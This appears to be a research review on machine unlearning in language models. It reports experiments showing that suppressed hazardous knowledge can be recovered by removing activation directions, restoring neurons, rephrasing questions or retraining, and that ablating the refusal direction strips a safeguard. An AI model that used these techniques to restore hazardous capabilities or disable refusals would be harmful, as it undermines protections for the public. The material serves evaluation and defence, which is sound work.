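In negative preference optimization (NPO) with β = 1, the downward push on log P has strength 2r/(1 + r), where r = P/P₀ is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. The strength starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent, and falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers.

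Gradient ascent and NPO both measure success by the model's output probabilities. A model can therefore score well by computing the answer as before and cancelling it just before the output. Researchers can't easily tell whether training does this in a large model, because they can't read the stored facts directly from the weights.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, got round this problem by using two-layer networks that are small enough to read. They trained each network on a logical formula such as

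(x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀) or (x₉ and x₃ and x₀ and x₇) or …

The network must output "yes" when every variable in at least one bracket is true. Each bracket represents a piece of knowledge. In a trained network, the neurons that detect a bracket have visibly large positive weights on its variables, so a researcher can look for the bracket in the weights. Other neurons prevent false positives.

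The researchers tuned each unlearning method so that the network stopped recognising one bracket but could still recognise the others. They then compared the weights on the forgotten bracket's variables before and after, using a distance of 0 for an identical pattern and about 1 for an unrelated one:

| Method | Neurons that detect brackets | Neurons that prevent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 |
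| Subtracting a task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 |

Gradient ascent left the pattern almost unchanged, as measured by a distance that ignores the overall size of the weights. So did subtracting a task vector, which is the weight change from fine-tuning on the target. Both methods may have weakened the pattern, which this distance would not detect, but neither removed it.

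Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first on everything except the forgotten bracket. A new network tends to arrange all its knowledge differently, so a distance of 1 doesn't prove on its own that knowledge of the bracket is gone. But retraining also supports that conclusion. When Kodama and colleagues retrained the networks on only the other brackets, the forgotten one came back in 46% of runs after gradient ascent, 83% after task-vector subtraction and none after distillation.

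These networks solve logic puzzles and have far fewer parts than a language model. They show that a network can fail completely on a piece of knowledge while keeping the weights that encode it, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap used WMDP's cybersecurity questions to look for hidden knowledge in publicly available models that had been trained to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before that training. According to 凤凰网, the test had 1,987 questions, and the researchers found two main ways in which the answers were hidden.

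In some models, cybersecurity text works like a backdoor trigger that disrupts the model's activations, much as happens under RMU. These models have apparently learned to malfunction on the topic. They include the models that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test.

Other models, unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to withstand later retraining), seemed to form the answer partway through the layers and then suppress it near the output. Unlearning had amplified a group of neurons that are normally active on every kind of text. Most became 3 to 50 times more active, and under TAR the increase reached several hundred times.

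Two experiments tested whether the answers could be brought back without retraining. In models made with K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several other cases, resetting a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning returned some of the suppressed answers to first place.

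Removing the direction is stronger evidence than restoring neurons. Taking something out of the activations can't teach a model cybersecurity, so the recovered answers must have been in the weights already. Restored neurons come from the original model and could bring back some knowledge, but this is unlikely to explain many answers. In the companion study by Shone and Dunlap, deleting a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 凤凰网.

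The K-FADE and CUT results also suggest that the count of 14 is too low. Before the researchers removed the direction, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half the questions, so they would not have counted as still knowing most of the answers, even though they did. A model's absence from the 14 is therefore not evidence that it has forgotten.

The opposite error is to mistake a score slightly above chance for hidden knowledge. Correct answers often read more naturally than the false ones written to go with them, so a model that had never been trained on cybersecurity would probably rank them first more than a quarter of the time. A share of 32% may be no higher than such a model would get. A rise to 72–84% after one subtraction is much harder to explain by wording alone.

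### Asking again in other words

Most users can't look inside a model, but they can rephrase a question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests how much supposedly forgotten knowledge rephrasing recovers. The 84.3% quoted at the start comes from this study, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They used TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions on each of about 200 invented authors, so they knew that anything a model had learned about these authors came from the dataset.

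They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors, then used six methods to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Four of the methods, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the model's weights. The other two change only the prompt. One adds worked examples, including a wrong answer to the question, and the other adds trained vectors.

The standard measure, forget quality, compares the model's behaviour on questions about the forgotten authors with that of a model trained without those authors. A score near 1 means the two models' behaviour is hard to tell apart. With 20 authors to forget, the two prompt-based methods scored 0.001 and 0.006. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all scored above 0.94, and RMU scored 0.581.

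For the harder test, the researchers took the four methods that change weights and the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised its attempts when they failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak:

| | Forget quality | Leaks, average of all styles | Leaks, multiple-choice style |
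|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

Unlearning seems to have achieved very little. The multiple-choice format leaked the least for every method, which is a problem because the field relies heavily on multiple-choice tests.

However, the table doesn't include the leak rate for a model not trained on information about these authors, which makes the other rates hard to interpret. Such a model could guess some answers, including the study's main example, that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The judge also made mistakes. It gave a leakage score of 0.739 to a reply that said this author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten replies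 agreed with the judge on seven.

NPO's 72.8% would mean almost complete forgetting if a model that never saw the authors would score 70% by this measure, but very little forgetting if such a model would score 10%. The published figures are compatible with either score.

Some of the leaks can't be guesses. One model correctly stated that the Kuwaiti author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Another, after NPO, repeated word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. So at least some of the knowledge survived, but how much is unknown.

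It is also unclear how much the rewording contributed. The plainest of the eight styles, which does little more than ask the question, had leak rates of 77.5–82.5%, above the average over all styles for three of the four methods. Gupta and colleagues don't give a leak rate for the original English questions. Forget quality measures something different, so the gap between 0.999 and 74.7% partly reflects the difference between the two measures.

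The researchers did try plain questions in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies leaked. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. In this test, they counted a reply as a leak if enough of its wording matched the reference answer, which can easily miss a correct answer in another language. They also give no rate for the model before unlearning, and a 3-billion-parameter model may simply be bad at recalling in Hindi what it learned in English.

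Whether a question leaked after one unlearning method was a poor predictor of whether it leaked after another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. A developer who tests one method therefore can't assume that the same facts are safe under a different one.

Perfectly matching the outputs of a model that never had the knowledge would not prove that the knowledge was removed. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes two models that gave the same outputs as one that had never learned an ability. The one built from weights that already contained the ability relearned it faster than the one built from random weights.

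### What ignorance looks like

A model that has lost a fact should behave like one that never learned it, usually by making a reasonable guess. Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to 凤凰网, the model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had lost the fact and guessed from what else it knew.

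A model that writes gibberish when asked about virology must be detecting the subject and reacting to it, because a model that has never studied virology can still write a grammatical sentence about it. The same is true of a model that gives one wrong answer with great confidence, as happened when Farrell and colleagues set a biology feature's activation to a large negative value.

A very low score can also be a sign that the knowledge is hidden. A model that scores 5% on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%, must still contain information about which answers are correct, because it consistently picks the others. Some unlearning methods make such scores more likely. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* includes one that trains the model on the incorrect answers to each question.

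An unlearned model may also still have the knowledge but refuse to use it, which can look like forgetting. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* proposes testing for this by removing the direction behind refusals and checking whether the models' scores on hazardous biology rise.

### A checklist of tests that need no retraining

Every test result needs an upper and a lower limit to compare it with. The original model gives the upper limit. The lower limit should come from a model that never saw the material, but such a model is rarely available for hazardous knowledge. A developer without one can write extra questions about invented facts of the same kind, which no model can know, and count how often a guess passes for a correct answer. This check would have resolved much of the doubt about the Microsoft study.

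The most common test that looks inside a model is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict the answer. In a 2025 study, researchers tried to make models forget whole skills by training them on random answers. The models' performance collapsed on some tasks, but linear probes on their activations could still do those tasks reliably. A probe can mislead because, with enough examples, it may learn the task itself. Running the same probe on a model without the knowledge shows how much of the probe's success comes from its own learning.

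A clear failure on one test is usually stronger evidence than passes on several, because a pass rules out only one way the knowledge could be hidden. If removing a direction brings back hundreds of correct answers, the knowledge was there, even if the model passed every other test. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The last three, like removing the refusal direction, require access to the weights, so a company that offers its model only through a web service can run them but its customers can't.

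| Test | What counts as a pass | What a pass shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask standard multiple-choice questions | A score close to guessing and not well below it | The model doesn't pick the answer in this format | That the model would fail in any other format |
| Read its written answers on the subject | Fluent, plausible guesses | The model isn't breaking down or refusing on the topic | That the guesses are honest ignorance, since training can also teach plausible wrong answers |
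| Compare the probabilities of the full answers | The correct one ranks first no more often than in a model without the knowledge | The final output doesn't favour the answer | That nothing is disrupting the model before the output, as in the K-FADE and CUT models |
| Reword and translate the questions, with an automated search | No more leaks than from a model without the knowledge | Users who try about as hard will probably fail | That a better search would fail too |
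| Remove the refusal direction | Scores stay low | Ordinary refusal isn't hiding the knowledge | That no other mechanism is |
| Remove the average shift that unlearning caused on the subject | Scores stay low | No single direction is hiding most of the knowledge | That several directions, or a disruption that varies with the input, aren't hiding it |
| Restore the few neurons that changed most | Few answers return | No small group of neurons is blocking the answers | That a block spread over thousands of neurons isn't |
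| Train probes on the middle layers | They do no better than on a model without the knowledge | This kind of probe can't read the answer at those layers | That a more complex probe, or the model's own later layers, couldn't use what is there |

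## Whether a removal survives further training

Most models are modified after their developers finish them. A behaviour removed by an edit may return during routine training on something else, or because someone is trying to restore it.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues tested the routine case on the five models whose answers they had shortened by editing the weights. They also edited a second copy of each model to remove the direction behind refusals. Removing refusals weakens a safeguard, but refusals are easy to count, and the same test would work for a harmful behaviour.

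They then trained all the weights of the edited models in two separate ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce 262,144 written answers from a general collection called OpenOrca. Roughly 260 of these answers (about 0.1%) were refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models wrote their own answers, another model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF also discouraged compliance with harmful requests, but less directly. Little in either dataset encouraged long answers.

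| Average of five models | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To compare models, they calculated how much of each edit's effect was left:

preservation = (original − after further training) / (original − edited)

A score of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none did. Editing Qwen3-14B cut its average answer from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and supervised fine-tuning brought it back up to 26.8, so the edit scores (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 0.29. The edit lost 71% of its effect even though the answers grew by less than ten tokens, because the original effect was only 13.7 tokens.

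After supervised fine-tuning, an average of 31% of the edit's effect on refusals remained. The share ranged from −4% in SOLAR-10.7B, which refused slightly more often than before the edit, to 56% in Llama-3-8B. The reduction in answer length lasted better, with an average of 73% remaining. The three Llama models kept the full reduction, but SOLAR lost all of it.

Glass and colleagues think the edits faded where the training data worked against them. The 260 refusals are a plausible cause, but nobody varied their number to check. RLHF used different data, a learning rate ten times lower and fewer than half as many steps, so the table doesn't show that RLHF weakens the edits less in general.

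### How a behaviour can return while the edit stays in place

Training reversed very little of the edit, even though some of the behaviour returned. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the chosen direction d, using the row of numbers dᵀW from the ablation formula. Training restored an average of 0.4% of what the edit had changed, and less than 2% in every run. By a stricter measure, which compares the full pattern of weight changes with the edit, training cancelled 0.09% of the edit on average and 0.79% at most. Across the 20 runs, how much of the behaviour returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit training had undone.

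Training changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along d as along a typical random direction. But the inputs that made the matrices write along d after training had little in common with those that had done so before the edit.

The earlier two-number example shows how a behaviour can return through a different direction. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that a neuron that detects harmful requests used to write d, which later layers turned into a refusal. Ablation changes the neuron's output to (0, 0). Training on some refusals might then change it to (0.4, −0.3). The component of this along d is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so the edit is still intact. If the later layers learn to respond to the new direction, the refusals return. The model could already recognise harmful requests and word a refusal, so training only had to reconnect the two.

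Glass and colleagues infer that something like this happened, but they didn't trace the new route. They examined only the matrices they had edited and didn't test whether ablating the same direction again would stop the refusals. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang cite related evidence from a 2024 study by Lo and colleagues, who found that models could quickly relearn an ablated concept by repurposing neurons with similar meanings.

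To know whether a removal has lasted, a developer has to test the behaviour again after each round of training. Checking that the edit is still in the weights isn't enough. Run-time steering has an advantage because the operator can compute a new vector from the fine-tuned model. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, may also undo a removal. Glass and colleagues point to research in which it brought back unlearned knowledge, and they suspect that it could weaken edits too.

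### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Someone who wants to restore a removed behaviour can choose training data for that purpose. The simplest relearning test imitates this by training the model on the removed material and counting the steps until the behaviour returns. The count is hard to interpret because the training may be teaching the material from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem with the test described at the start, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others.

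They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a developer had trained a model and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols, where Y is the correct answer and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning,

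I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so the test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain it on four of the groups.
4. Ask about the fifth.

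The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They tested unlearning on dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The 88% quoted at the start was the minimum for all three methods when unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on material the model was meant to retain, retraining brought back most of the dates.

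The recovery rate includes correct guesses, so it isn't the share of facts that survived. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still far above guessing.

The result was different for knowledge learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then made it unlearn them. Recovery was below 35% for two of the methods, not much more than guessing would produce, but it remained high for RMU. Although this was only one dataset, it suggests that tests on invented facts, such as the fictional authors in the Microsoft study, can make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining. It also offers some hope for removing something the model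 learned recently.

A model can pass this test without having lost the facts if unlearning hid each fact in a different way, because retraining on some of them might not expose the others. To check whether the test works when the hiding is very selective, Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to store birthdays in the first half of a model's layers. They then ran unlearning on the second half only, while requiring the model to keep other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also recovered knowledge from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, although this took a wider search through training settings.

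The test is hard to apply to skills. Practice on one programming problem helps with others, so it is difficult to find a retraining set that doesn't teach what the test measures.

### Unlearning that spares what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang think that unlearned facts come back because unlearning damages too much. They compared the weight changes that would make a model forget "The capital of France is Paris" with those for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.84, so unlearning the first fact would also damage the second a lot. Most of the damage presumably falls on things the two facts share, such as the general idea of a capital. Retraining on other facts can repair these shared parts, which brings back the targeted fact.

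Their method, CIR, tries to keep the shared parts out of the weight change. Training changes an MLP matrix by adding up products of the form g aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. CIR finds the average of the activations and the 24 directions, p₁ to p₂₄, in which they vary most. Leaving out the average, which it removes first, it calculates

a′ = a − (a · p₁)p₁ − … − (a · p₂₄)p₂₄

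It removes 36 directions from the gradients in the same way, then builds the weight change from g′ and a′. This is directional ablation applied to the training signal instead of the running model. The directions it removes are common to many texts, so what remains should be more specific to the target fact. Unlearning stops once the model's loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with selected WMDP questions. Like Deeb and Roger, they retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. After retraining, CIR still lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity, even though the alternatives could raise the loss by 3%.

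These multiples are large partly because the alternatives did so badly. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so an 80-fold advantage means the best alternative's lasting effect on biology was at most 1.25 points. The question sets were also small (112 questions for biology and 165 for cybersecurity). Still, this is an encouraging result on a test that earlier methods had failed. In a further run on cybersecurity, CIR was allowed to raise the loss by up to 1%, but the lasting benefit grew surprisingly little. This fits the explanation that forgetting caused by general damage is easy to reverse.

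### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach is distillation, which discards the old weights and trains a new network to imitate the unlearned one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this helps a removal survive further training in language models as well as in the small logic networks described earlier.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In a second experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Standard unlearning methods suppressed the unwanted abilities, but a little retraining brought them back. The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised one of the same size. These copies relearned the abilities much more slowly, and some were nearly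 as slow as a model whose training data had never included the unwanted material, which is the comparison standard (c) requires.

Distillation helps because the new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't learn abilities that never affect them. But it will copy anything that unlearning failed to suppress, along with any damage that unlearning caused. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distilling that model improved resistance to relearning less than distilling the others did.

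The main drawback is the cost, because the new model has to learn everything from scratch. Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the starting point for the repair is

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while α = 1 and β = 1 produce an entirely fresh model. Between these settings, a larger α slows relearning but increases the compute needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

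The results on a more realistic model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrank every weight by a quarter. This slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could afford a longer repair. Many developers already distill their models to produce cheaper versions, so unlearning first would add little to the cost.

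### Giving a model a part to delete

A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can plan for removal from the start. The simplest way is to filter the unwanted subject out of the training data, but it's hard to label billions of documents accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology texts. Only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

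Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the text but controls which weights learn from it. They set aside a few attention heads and neurons for the unwanted subject, and treat each training text according to its label:

- Text on the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights. The rest of the model helps to make the predictions but doesn't learn from them.
- For text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
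- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology, in a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After deleting these, they retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model:

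| How biology was removed | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did. Some of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall, since it would have needed 5–6% more compute to match an ordinary model's general performance. When the researchers compared the masked model with a less fully trained filtered model of similar general ability, the two relearning curves converged in the later stages.

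The method also works well when some labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changes mainly those weights. The proportion that leaked into the rest of the model fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

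### GRAM

Selective gradient masking gives the developer one part to delete. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, provides several parts that an operator can switch on and off separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, gave every MLP block a large core and four small modules. The modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. If h is the input, the block's output is

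E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

E₁ is the core, the other four Es are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0. Training handles one batch of text at a time:

1. For general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. In one batch out of five, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.
2. For text on virology, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and other shared weights learn from only about half of such batches.
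3. The modules for other subjects stay off and don't change.

The other three subjects work the same way as virology. After training, the operator can turn each module on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations of a single model. A biosecurity laboratory could have the virology module on while the public version has it off. Turning on all four modules also worked, although they had never been on together during training.

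Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In the experiments on real data, these weights were frozen for only about half of the dual-use batches. This was a deliberate compromise, because freezing them for every dual-use batch separates the subjects better but makes the model worse at the subjects the operator wants to keep.

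To measure performance, Roland and colleagues asked how far through its training an ordinary model had been when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 0.8 means 80% of the way through. They first tested GRAM on children's stories, with four topics as the removable subjects, and compared it with separate models trained on filtered data. They also included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text:

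| | General stories | Topics to keep | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models still score 0.78 on topics they have never seen, because predicting a children's story mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English. The difference between knowing a topic and not knowing it is easier to see in the stories themselves. One begins with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound outside. GRAM had him find a small glowing alien when its module for alien encounters was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The robot version is a fluent guess, which is consistent with the model really not knowing the topic.

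The results were similar for the four real subjects in a model with 800 million parameters. Producing five versions of the model would have required five training runs with filtering, but GRAM needed only one. The researchers then retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The removal held up about as well with GRAM as with filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

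Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. The one exception was an unusually high score on the retained subject at 5 billion parameters, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters.

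Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but the attack was relatively much weaker against the largest model. It always used half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of what the smallest model had available on each subject but only about 0.2% for the largest. The researchers say that an attacker with much more data should expect to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

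A simpler method did almost as well in most of these tests. It trains a model on general text alone, then adds a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM had an advantage when several subjects were switched on together and when half of the training text had no labels. In the second case, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods treat unlabelled text as general text, so the model learns the unwanted subjects from it.

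These scores measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect how useful it would be to an attacker. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning or RLHF, which any commercial model would go through. Some harmful knowledge may also overlap too much with useful knowledge for any method to separate them. Deleting a module also doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with data filtering. Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

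### Blocking a direction while the model learns

Gradient masking and GRAM both begin in pretraining. Concept ablation fine-tuning is applied later and is meant to stop a model from picking up a fault during a particular round of fine-tuning. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested it on the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause.

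They first fine-tuned a model in the usual way and looked for the main directions in which its activations had changed. They read the texts that scored highest or lowest along each direction and picked out the directions connected with illegal activities, violence or secrets. They then fine-tuned the original model on the same code, removing these directions from the activations at every step. The model couldn't use the directions to improve its predictions, so it had to learn the task in another way. After training, they ran the model without removing anything.

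Misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Both models could still write insecure code, as the training data had taught them to. Training on fewer examples didn't explain the improvement, and removing random directions worked less well. A commenter on the post pointed out that work on persona vectors had achieved a similar result by adding the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it, so that the model didn't need to learn it.

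kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model might find a way round the blocked directions or learn a different fault that nobody had thought to block. The method also failed on one multiple-choice task, because the researchers couldn't find directions that separated two related points of grammar. For emergent misalignment, they think that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data would probably work better. They suggest their method for cases where such examples aren't available.

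None of these three methods is designed to remove anything from a finished model. Gradient masking and GRAM work because the unwanted knowledge collects in one place from the start of training. In an ordinary model, that knowledge has already spread, and adding an empty module afterwards would not collect it. Shilov and colleagues mention a method that tries to move unwanted knowledge into new neurons after training. Gradient masking and GRAM also require the developer to choose the subjects in advance and label at least some of the text, so there would be no module to delete for a backdoor that nobody knew about or a tendency to deceive that appeared only after release.

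Concept ablation fine-tuning can protect an existing model during its next round of training, but it doesn't remove faults the model already has. To remove those, the developer has to choose between unlearning methods that have passed only small relearning tests and distillation, which can take most of the compute needed for a new training run.
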